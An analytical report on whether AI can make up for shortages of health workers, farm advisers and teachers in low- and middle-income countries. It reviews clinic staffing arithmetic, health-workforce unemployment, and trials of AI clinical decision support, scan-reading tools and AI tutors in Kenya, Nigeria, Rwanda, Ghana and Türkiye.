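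Farm advice is further from its target than either. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization recommends one extension agent for every 500 to 2,000 rural inhabitants. In Nigeria, each public agent serves between 5,000 and 10,000 farmers. *Organisational Capacities and Management of Agricultural Extension Services in Nigeria* (Davis, Lion and Arokoyo, 2019) puts the number of such agents at only about 7,000. Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* (2025) gives a more recent estimate within the same range. The shortfall is larger than these ratios suggest, because the UN guideline counts everyone in a farming household, while the Nigerian figures count only farmers.

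India has about 5,000 farmers per extension worker, although its guidelines call for one per 400 to 1,100, depending on the terrain. The World Bank also says India has about 120,000 extension professionals. At 5,000 farmers each, they would serve 600 million farmers, roughly as many people as work in the whole Indian economy, so the ratio probably counts only the minority of these professionals who visit farms.

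### Three ways to add skills

The World Bank contrasts a case where AI added a service with one where it took over paid work. Around 2023, maize farmers in Kenya began asking a WhatsApp chatbot about planting and pests, which they could previously discuss only during occasional visits from a government officer. At an Indian outsourcing firm, the same technology took over account lookups and routine troubleshooting from customer service staff. The Kenyan chatbot also overlaps with paid work, because the farm visits were part of the officers' jobs.

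The bank expects the largest gains where skills are scarcest, an idea it takes from economists' work on "weak links". The scarcest input limits what a clinic or school can produce, so adding a little more of it helps most. AI could supply more skill in three ways.

AI can lower the skill a job requires by doing the most expert tasks, so that people with less training can do the rest. The bank's list of scarce jobs where this could happen includes pharmacists, dieticians and university teachers, but not doctors, nurses, schoolteachers or farm advisers. This route therefore offers the least support for the services claim.

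AI can also move tasks to people in a neighbouring occupation, which is called *task shifting*. A junior extension officer with an AI tool might identify a pest or interpret a soil reading, which used to require a trained agronomist. The agronomist could then spend that time on harder problems.

The third route is to make existing staff faster at their current work. A teacher who marks essays with AI keeps the same job and has more time to teach.

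The World Bank presents these routes as theory and says the evidence on each is still developing. It considers their overall effect on employment uncertain, and says AI unambiguously creates jobs only when it creates new kinds of task. *Global Automation Atlas (2026)* is more pessimistic, and finds that where AI could affect a task in low- and middle-income countries, it would mostly substitute for labour. But software can take over all of a nurse's notes without removing her job. Whether she keeps it depends on how many patients are waiting and who pays her.

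### A clinic that turns patients away

Suppose a clinic has two nurses who each work 480 minutes a day. A visit takes 16 minutes, including paperwork, and 90 patients come each day. The number they can see is:

patients seen = the smaller of (patients who come) and (nurses × 480 ÷ minutes per visit)

The nurses can see only 60 of the 90 patients who come, so they turn 30 away. The table shows what happens if AI shortens each visit, and what happens if the health ministry then cuts a post.

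| Situation | Nurses | Minutes per visit | Patients seen | Patients turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 16 | 60 | 30 |
| AI does the paperwork | 2 | 12 | 80 | 10 |
| AI also takes medical histories | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0 |
| AI does the paperwork and the ministry cuts a post | 1 | 12 | 40 | 50 |
| AI does both and the ministry cuts a post | 1 | 8 | 60 | 30 |

In the second row, AI lets the clinic see 20 more patients a day, and nobody loses a job. In the fourth row, patients are worse off than they would be without AI. In the last row, AI replaces a nurse, and the clinic sees 60 patients a day, as before, but spends less on wages.

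The queue protects the nurses' jobs only until visits are short enough for two nurses to see everyone, which happens at about 10.7 minutes a visit (960 minutes ÷ 90 patients). At 8 minutes a visit, they would have 240 minutes left over, or half of one nurse's day. They could spend longer with each patient, or more people might come once they hear that the clinic no longer turns anyone away. A ministry short of money might instead pay for only one and a half nurses.

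### Assisting a nurse or doing without one

Every clinic in the table still has a nurse. AI that assists nurses can't help a village without one, and someone has to pay the nurse's salary. But a nurse can examine patients, give injections and notice when the software is wrong.

The strong version of the services claim is full substitution, in which patients use an app without a health worker. This is the version that would help the people with the least access to care. It could reach far more people, and each extra conversation costs little. But patients with no medical training would have to judge whether the advice is safe, so full substitution requires much more reliable AI.

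Task shifting falls between the two. Rwanda's technology minister told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that AI tools would support the country's 60,000 or more community health workers, Medical Device Network reported. Rwanda has over four of these workers per 1,000 people, but only about one professional health worker per 1,000. If AI could help community health workers do more of a nurse's work, Rwanda would gain a lot of capacity without waiting for nurses to train. But people with less training are also less able to spot a bad suggestion. Even trained staff can struggle, as health workers did in a Nigerian study that the World Bank cites.

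### Is the real shortage one of salaries?

WHO estimates that 943,000 trained health workers in its African region were unemployed in 2024. Among new graduates, unemployment ranges from 46% to 69%, according to Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035*. In some countries, up to half of the health workers officially counted as employed are unpaid volunteers, according to Ghana News Agency's *Africa's Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026).

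*The paradoxical surplus of health workers in Africa* (Hutchinson, Kiwanuka and colleagues, 2024) describes underemployed and unemployed nurses, midwives, doctors and pharmacists alongside understaffed public services. Both can occur at once because need, demand and supply are different quantities, which *Unsalaried health workers in Sierra Leone* separates. *Need* is how many workers the population requires, *demand* is how many paid jobs exist, and *supply* is how many trained people want one. A country that needs 100 nurses, pays for 50 and has trained 60 has 50 fewer paid nurses than it needs and ten trained nurses without paid jobs.

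After the WHO classed Ghana as having a health workforce crisis in 2006, the government expanded training and let private colleges train nurses and midwives. It then couldn't afford to employ all the graduates, according to *The imperative of evidence-based health workforce planning and implementation*.

In the clinic example, if a third nurse lives nearby and is out of work, hiring her would let the clinic see all 90 patients, ten more than it could see if AI did the paperwork. The ministry should therefore compare AI with the staff it could hire for the same money, rather than with doing nothing. Horizon1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme, has $50 million for 1,000 clinics and their surrounding communities, or $50,000 per clinic. In most low-income countries, that would pay a nurse for several years. Part of the money will presumably go on developing tools that other clinics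 can use cheaply later, whereas every additional nurse needs another salary.

Hiring all 943,000 unemployed health workers would fill only about a seventh of the region's shortage of 6.7 million. The true number of unemployed may be somewhat higher, since Down To Earth also reports an average unemployment rate of 27%, while 943,000 people would be only about 14% of the region's trained workers. The 27% may instead be an average that counts small countries as much as large ones. Hiring alone wouldn't close the gap in either case, and training a doctor takes almost ten years.

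A lack of money limits hiring, but countries could perhaps spend more. According to a WHO briefing, employing the trained health workers who are unemployed would require 43% more funding for the health workforce. WHO's *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers* estimates that countries would have to spend an extra $4 to $6 per person a year to close the whole gap. For a region of roughly 1.2 billion people, that comes to between $5 billion and $7 billion a year. The World Bank says AI "may be the only realistic strategy" for some services where skilled staff are critically scarce. That is plausible for reading scans, because low-income countries have hardly any radiologists to hire, but much less convincing for nursing in a country with thousands of unemployed nurses.

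Doctors can also be scarce for a different reason than nurses. In Nigeria, hospitals often advertise for doctors and fail to fill the posts because many doctors don't want to work there, the head of the resident doctors' association told BusinessDay. Where posts stay empty, AI can take work off the remaining doctors without keeping an unemployed doctor out of a job.

The figure of 44 million missing teachers also measures need, based on the goal of schooling for every child, rather than how many posts governments could pay for. Nigeria's farm advice service, known as extension, is clearly short of money. Agriculture gets 2–3% of the national budget and extension gets 4–8% of that, according to Trust Radio, which leaves extension with less than 0.25% of the budget. A country that spends so little on extension agents may well be unwilling to pay for AI advice too, although advice by phone would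 need far less money to reach the same number of farmers.

### What if drugs or laboratories run short next?

The weak-links argument also implies a limit on how much AI can help. If advice is the scarcest part of a service, AI that supplies it will help a lot until something else runs short. For example, a clinic that can see 80 patients with AI's help may have enough antibiotics for only 60.

According to WHO, African health workers diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so about 25 patients in 100 get both (0.62 × 0.40). If AI made every diagnosis correct and the treatment rate stayed the same, that number would rise to 40. This would be a large improvement, but the other 60 patients would still not get the right treatment.

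AI could also raise the second figure where staff choose the wrong drug because they don't know the right one. It can't help when the right drug is out of stock, and it doesn't replace a nurse who hasn't come to work. WHO estimates that staff absences cost African health systems up to 20% of their wage bills.

Once AI eases one shortage, the next bottleneck may also be a shortage of people. In Ethiopia, laboratory staff and medical specialists are among the scarcest health workers, according to *Examining the supply and need of health workforce in Ethiopia*. If an AI tool correctly led nurses to order more blood tests and refer more patients to surgeons, waits for both would grow.

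Advice alone is more useful in some services than in others. A farmer who learns that rain is coming can delay spreading fertiliser without buying anything, and a pupil can practise fractions with a tutoring program and a pencil, but a woman in obstructed labour needs an operating theatre. Better advice can also save scarce supplies. According to the World Bank, AI that verifies malaria tests in Kenyan drug shops has lowered the cost of treatment per infected patient by directing subsidised drugs to people who have the disease.

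### Will governments hire fewer people?

Governments could use AI to replace workers without dismissing anyone, for example by leaving posts empty when nurses retire or by reducing the number of places at medical schools. The World Bank warns that a growing belief that AI can do everything could weaken support for education and training, though it has not observed this happening.

Such a mistake would take years to notice and correct. If a government cut its medical school intake in 2027 because it expected virtual doctors, it would notice the missing graduates only in the mid-2030s. If the software had disappointed by then, training more doctors would take almost another decade.

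Governments have so far committed to the opposite course. In August 2026, African health ministers adopted a plan to train, employ and keep 3 million more health workers by 2035. They also aim to cut average unemployment among health workers from 27% to 13%. But health ministers don't control national budgets, so funding the plan will be harder than adopting it.

In principle, the size of the shortage gives health workers some protection against displacement. The region has 46% of the health workers it needs, so doubling the productivity of each one would still give it the equivalent of only 92%. Gates hopes, "if possible", to make the Horizon1000 clinics twice as efficient. However, finance ministries decide how many nurses to employ by what they can afford, and a ministry under pressure could respond to higher productivity by employing fewer nurses to save money. A condition in the funding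 agreement, such as a promise to keep the number of posts at or above its current level, would protect jobs more reliably than the shortage itself.

A related risk of task shifting is that AI could make it easier for governments to get skilled work from people they don't pay properly. Many community health workers get only a small stipend or nothing. This arrangement might get care to more patients, but it would not create the decent jobs that unemployed graduates are waiting for.

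### Will specialists still emigrate?

Health workers will probably keep leaving African countries, because AI does little about their reasons for going. WHO cites poor working conditions and limited career prospects, and 46% of health workers in African facilities say they intend to migrate, though most people who say this won't go soon, or at all. The Ghana News Agency reports that for every ten doctors and nurses working in the region, at least one works abroad. If one returned for every ten working there, the region would have about a tenth more doctors and nurses, which would be valuable but far short of what it needs.

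How much emigration reduces care at home also depends partly on whether the emigrants had jobs. An unemployed nurse who moves to Britain doesn't immediately reduce care at home, but an experienced surgeon's departure may force a department to close. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) reports that in May 2026 member states updated WHO's code on recruiting health workers from abroad for the first time in 16 years. A paper for WHO's executive board says that rich countries contravene the code if they recruit on a large scale from countries with shortages and disregard mutual benefit.

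AI could make a country less dependent on the professionals most likely to emigrate. A community health worker's brief training is unlikely to qualify her for a hospital job in Canada, so skills that AI adds to her work will tend to stay in her village. But if AI lets more people do expert work, it could hold down experts' pay. The World Bank thinks that any fall in pay would be smaller in developing countries, where demand for services has more room to grow. Extra demand from patients who can't pay doesn't raise a government doctor's salary, though, and a job abroad may look even better to her.

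## Does AI improve health care where doctors are scarce?

AI assistants have helped health workers in poorer countries write better notes and treatment plans, but trials have not yet shown that patients recover better as a result. The evidence is stronger for AI that reads X-rays and eye scans. Most of these studies test the weak version of the services claim, in which AI assists a health worker.

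### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, see most of the patients. They treat conditions ranging from coughs to diabetes, often with no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that checks an officer's work during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works and what happened when Penda gave it to half of its clinicians.

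The officer types notes into the patient's electronic record as usual. Each time she leaves an important box, such as the diagnosis, the software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the record so far and a summary of the relevant treatment guidelines. The model replies with a colour and a reason. Green means it found no problem. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red, which can appear when she hasn't recorded the patient's vital signs, for example, opens a window that she must acknowledge before she can continue, but she still makes every decision.

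Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. An earlier version gave feedback only when officers asked for it, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. Using the tool would avoid about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Those figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly 35 of every 100 visits without AI and 29 with it, and treatment errors in about 55 without it and 48 with it.

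In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. The study also has a conflict of interest, since 17 of its 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Grading by GPT-4.1 showed larger reductions than grading by physicians, 19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors, which is a reason to distrust studies that use one AI model to grade another's work.

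### The randomised trial

A team mostly from outside Penda then ran a randomised trial of the same tool with Gates Foundation funding. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results. Between April and July 2025, 52 randomly chosen clinical officers worked with AI Consult and 51 worked without it. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to find out whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from something like a missed diagnosis. Two family physicians from a panel of six independently judged each reported case without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third decided if they disagreed.

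Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). The researchers compared the groups with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (failures ÷ successes with AI) ÷ (failures ÷ successes without AI)

A ratio below 1 favours AI. The ratio was 1.08 in the raw counts, which slightly favours working without AI, and 0.77 after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers.

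The reversal most likely arose because the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw an officer who had AI Consult, while at the Pipeline clinic only 90 of 675 did. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman do worse for other reasons, such as being sicker when they arrive, the raw figures make AI look worse than it is. The adjusted estimate is more trustworthy, and in 14 of the 16 clinics the result pointed in AI's favour.

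The result is still compatible with no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% cut in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A reduction of five per 1,000 would be well worth having from a tool that costs four cents a patient to run, but the trial was too small to establish it.

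When the physicians graded the records of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better grade for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. The trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosed high blood pressure or spotted malnutrition, although the fever and malnutrition comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient.

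Officers also often failed to follow good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The physicians thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the usual mistake was probably disregarding it, which a more capable model would not correct.

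The results at Penda may not apply to a typical African clinic. Several years earlier, Penda had added simple decision trees to its records system and taken other steps to improve quality, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. That left less for AI to improve. A rural government clinic may have much more room for improvement, but AI Consult can't work there if nurses keep records on paper, because it needs electronic records.

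An average can also hide a few large benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sign on any other day. One such case barely changes a failure rate across thousands of patients, and most of the benefit to the child will come long after the 14 days the trial measured.

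### Checking the advice against the patient

The physicians who graded the Kenyan notes never met the patients. If an officer forgets to ask about a symptom, the notes omit it, and the plan may still look sensible to the grader. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, addressed this problem at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having a doctor examine every patient as well.

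A community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma, saw the patient first and wrote a plan. A language model commented on it, and the worker wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the AI couldn't harm anyone. Later the doctor rated both of the worker's plans without being told which was which. The effect of AI is then simple to calculate:

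effect = average of (rating of revised plan − rating of first plan)

Both plans concern the same patient, so differences between patients cancel out. But doctors tended to judge whichever plan they read first more harshly, and for the first few weeks a software error always put the plan written without AI first. The researchers therefore left those visits out of the ratings, keeping 491 of the 660.

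The health workers reported that the advice helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the first plans, and that share was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%. The number of tests that the doctors thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

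Laboratory results were no more encouraging. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections, whether or not anyone had ordered a test. After the AI's comments, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and only one was positive. About 11% of the patients screened had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. The numbers are small, but they are no evidence that the AI could tell who needed testing.

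The AI did better on malaria, which was rare because the study took place in the dry season. Health workers dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker kept the drug and removed the test.

### Who judged the plans correctly?

Senior academic doctors in Kano also read the notes for 59 of the patients, mostly ones for whom the stakes were high or the AI had made a large difference. They were far more impressed than the doctors who had examined the same people:

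| Who rated the plans | First plans with an error | Change after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, from the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
| On-site doctors, who had examined the patient | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |

The study would have counted as a success for AI if the academics had been the only ones rating the plans. Much of their disagreement with the on-site doctors concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose care the AI's advice had changed. The academics thought the changes would prevent a lot of harm. The on-site doctors may have doubted that these patients would keep taking the tablets, or cared more about the complaint that brought them in. The academics had more training, so they could be right about the long-term risks.

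The on-site doctors also made mistakes, failing to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. A plan that differs from the doctor's is therefore not always worse, and the study may understate the value of the advice. But the laboratory tests, which don't depend on any doctor's opinion, showed no significant improvement in detecting disease or matching treatment to it.

The study also casts doubt on the common assurance that a human will catch the AI's mistakes. The model made nearly four suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. This is a serious problem for task shifting. Better notes would help only a little. Given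 the doctor's own description of each patient, the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the doctor's.

### Tests with written questions

Language models do much better on written questions than in clinics. The most relevant test comes from Rwanda, where 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about cases they typically see. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five models with answers from Rwandan doctors and nurses. Experts scored the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, such as whether an answer left out anything important, using a scale from 1 to 5.

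Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both averaged about 4.5, and the doctors scored about 0.8 points less than Gemini-2. The researchers ran the whole test in Kinyarwanda for 105 of the questions. Four of the models scored 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the doctors and nurses. The fifth, a specialised medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable.

A drop of 0.15 points is reassuringly small, but the study's conditions were easier for the models than real visits would be. The researchers had trained the health workers to describe cases completely and to record them somewhere quiet. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, or about one in five, and linguists corrected the machine transcripts of the rest. In another Rwandan study, cited by the World Bank, nearly a quarter of the recordings of actual consultations were inaudible or incomplete.

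The scoring may also have favoured the models. The doctors and nurses gave shorter answers and lost marks mostly for what they left out. A busy community health worker might prefer the shorter answers.

In Pakistan, researchers tested whether AI helps fully qualified doctors. According to LUMS, the university that led the trial, 58 physicians took a 20-hour course on using AI and then worked through diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those with ordinary online resources. GPT-4o alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, but doctors outperformed it in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs or circumstances it missed.

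LUMS concludes that access to AI is not enough and that doctors need training to use it safely. That may well be true, but the trial can't show it, because both groups took the training course. Testing it would require a third group that had GPT-4o but no training.

### Why better answers may not mean better health

A high score on written cases shows that a model gives good advice when somebody has already collected the right facts. For a patient to benefit, a health worker must notice and record those facts, recognise good advice and act on it. The clinic must also have the drug, and the patient must take it. In Kano the process often failed at note-taking and at choosing which advice to follow, and in Nairobi it failed when officers disregarded alerts.

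Many patients also recover regardless of the care they get. At Penda, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed within 14 days for only about 2% of patients. Most of those errors evidently did no visible short-term harm, perhaps because the patients had illnesses, such as colds, that clear up without treatment.

This makes real improvements hard to detect. Suppose AI prevents 13% of treatment errors, as the first Penda study found, and failures fall by the same proportion, from 2% to 1.74%. The usual formula for the number of patients a trial needs in each group is:

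*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The formula gives about 43,000 patients per group, nine times as many as in the Kenyan trial. A trial would need even more because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer, and Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on them.

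So the lack of a clear benefit in Nairobi is weak evidence that AI Consult doesn't work, though it is stronger evidence against a large effect, such as halving treatment failures. A trial of this size also can't rule out rare harms.

The models in these studies are also old. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which was already behind OpenAI's best model when the trial began, and the Nigerian study used GPT-4 (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery*). Current models would probably order fewer pointless anaemia tests, but they would still depend on what a health worker asks the patient and writes down.

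### Tools that read scans

Predictive AI has a better record, partly because its task is narrower. Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis works from the image rather than anyone's notes, and a laboratory can check whether its result was right. The WHO has recommended such software for screening since 2021. The World Bank calls it one of the most accurate ways to screen and cites a trial in Malawi in which it helped patients start treatment.

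A screening tool's usefulness depends on its *sensitivity*, the share of sick people it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity screens 1,000 people, ten of whom have tuberculosis. It flags nine of the ten, but also 198 healthy people (20% of 990). The clinic must then do laboratory tests on 207 people to find nine cases, so the benefit of screening is limited by the clinic's ability to follow up.

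AI's value for money depends on what it replaces. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a government assessment found that the AI program qXR was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists at clinics that already took X-rays. At screening camps in Nigeria, organisers had to pay for portable X-ray machines as well as software licences. Adding AI to a symptom check there raised costs considerably and found only eight more cases.

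AI saved money in India by doing work that radiologists were paid to do, but it was expensive in Nigeria, where it added a new service. This complicates the hope that AI will fill gaps without competing for jobs. Still, AI can find tuberculosis in people who don't yet feel ill, whom a symptom check would miss and who may otherwise infect others.

AI can also screen the eyes of people with diabetes for damage that leads to blindness. Clinics in Bangladesh that used it screened 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients whose scans were graded by AI were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral than those who waited for a person to grade theirs. The gain in Rwanda came from speed, which matters most where the nearest specialist is far away. Patients with damaged eyes still need a specialist for treatment.

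### Messages sent straight to patients

Messaging services come closer to the strong version of the claim, because they reach people at home. PROMPTS, a Kenyan service, sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. AI helps sort the questions so staff can deal with the urgent ones first. Researchers have evaluated PROMPTS in a trial across 40 health facilities.

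A trial like that can show whether mothers benefit from the service, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the reminders or the staff who reply. *AI for Health*, a research digest written for donors, notes that most programmes combine AI with new equipment, training or services, and that studies rarely isolate what the AI contributed. It also finds that the best-studied tools tend to use older kinds of AI.

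Some evidence supports chatbots that work without a health worker. The World Bank reports that chatbots that answer questions about vaccines can significantly increase uptake, and that one in Mexico that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, can improve mental health at low cost. Both tasks leave a fair amount of room for error, so these results are little evidence that a chatbot could safely judge urgent symptoms.

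### How much evidence is there?

Very little of the research on AI in health care tests whether it improves care where doctors are scarce. In March 2026, Sautmann and Weinert (2026) searched more than 280,000 papers with help from GPT-5 and found 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and the staff meant to use it, in a poorer country or another setting with few resources. Of those, 17 measured the tool's causal effect, less than 0.2% of the 9,762. Not all 17 measured patients' health, because the review also counted effects on the quality, quantity or cost of care.

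Funders have started to pay for better studies. In February 2026 the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $60 million over three years to evaluating AI in health care in low- and middle-income countries, according to The Borgen Project. The first round is for tools that help frontline workers with tasks such as triage and diagnosis, according to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*. Applications were due in April 2026, so results from large trials are unlikely for some time. A "silent" trial, which tests an AI assistant on real cases without letting it affect anyone's care, is a sensible step between testing AI on written questions and running a full trial. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced one in Rwanda.

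### Horizon1000

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI are going ahead without those results. They announced Horizon1000 in January 2026, about a year after the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026). The programme is meant to reach its 1,000 clinics by 2028. It starts in Rwanda and is due to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria (HLTH, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026).

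OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the $50 million as "funding and technology", so some of it may be free use of OpenAI's models rather than money a health ministry could spend on nurses. The foundation also works with Anthropic, but none of the trials in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda or Pakistan tested an Anthropic model.

The evidence so far gives reason to expect tidier records and somewhat fewer errors from Horizon1000, at least in clinics that already keep electronic records. It gives much less reason to expect visibly healthier patients by 2028. But the programme is large enough to test whether patients' health improves. Even if each clinic saw only 1,000 patients a year, the programme would cover a million patients annually, far more than the roughly 86,000 a trial would need to detect the small effect calculated above. For such a test, health ministries would have to choose at random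 which clinics get the tools first, and follow patients at the others in the meantime.

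## Does AI improve learning where teachers are scarce?

AI tutors have raised test scores in trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone, by more than most education programmes in poorer countries. A teacher was in the room in all three, so the results support using AI to help teachers but are weak evidence that it would help pupils who have no teacher. Pupils who use a chatbot to get answers can also learn less than they would without it.

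Hopes for AI tutoring rest on the results of human tutoring. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils taught one to one scored two standard deviations higher than pupils in ordinary classes. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* reports that later studies found an average gain of only about half a standard deviation, which is still enough to move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to ahead of about 70 of them. Most school systems can't afford human tutors, so software that does even part of their job for a few dollars would be valuable.

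### An after-school chatbot in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested an English programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City. Over six weeks in mid-2024, pupils aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions in their school's computer lab. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher began each session by giving pupils a prompt to type, which told the chatbot to act as a tutor rather than give answers. The teacher then walked around the room to keep pupils on task. Power cuts and lost connections were common, but most sessions went ahead.

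The researchers drew lots to decide which of 1,328 pupils who had volunteered would get a place. Those who won one scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who didn't. People usually quote this figure, but the test included questions about AI and digital skills, and the winners had just spent six weeks using a chatbot. The gain was 0.24 in English alone and 0.21 on the schools' own end-of-year English exam. The exam result is more convincing because the exam covered the whole year's material and the researchers didn't write it.

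One weakness of the trial is that only 64% of the winners and 50% of the other pupils took the final test. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways, and the effect stayed positive. Another weakness is that a third of the tested pupils came from a single school. Without that school, the overall gain falls by half, to 0.16, which could be due to chance.

### A maths tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana

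Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils message on WhatsApp. It has more than 500 short lessons, and a pupil who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Language models help interpret what pupils type. Rori runs on basic phones with slow connections and costs about $5 per pupil a year, which covers the software, phones and data but not the cost of the adult in the room.

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024) tested Rori at 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created it. At five of the schools, chosen at random, pupils used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher present to solve technical problems. Between February and August 2023, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 at the other six schools. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations.

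This result is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned schools at random, but calculated statistical significance as if they had assigned each pupil separately. Like patients of the same clinical officer in Kenya, pupils at the same school tend to have similar results, so each extra pupil adds less information. The usual correction is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of pupils per school, about 43, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in progress that lies between schools. Henkel and colleagues don't report *ρ*. If it were 0.1, the design effect would be about 5.2. The 477 pupils would then provide as much information as about 90 independently assigned ones, and the result would narrowly miss statistical significance.

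The Rori schools also lost 30% of their pupils before the final test, compared with 20% at the other schools, and the pupils who left had started with lower scores. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a proposed full-scale trial in Ghana, which should give a firmer answer.

### When pupils ask for the answer

The best evidence of harm comes from a large high school in Türkiye. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes four 90-minute maths sessions held there with nearly 1,000 pupils in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes had only their notes and textbook, some also had a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a guarded version of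 the chatbot. Teachers had supplied the guarded version with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Standard chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the standard chatbot did better on practice problems, but their exam scores were 17% lower than those of pupils who never had it. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 got the answer right only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues think its mistakes did less damage than the pupils' habit of relying on it for answers. If so, current models, which make far fewer mistakes in school maths, could be just as harmful, because pupils who copy from them will get more correct answers in practice.

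The guarded chatbot avoided the harm, but it didn't raise exam scores either. Pupils who used it believed it had improved their scores, so satisfaction surveys are a poor guide to whether a tutor works. Pupils took the exam in the same session, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered months later.

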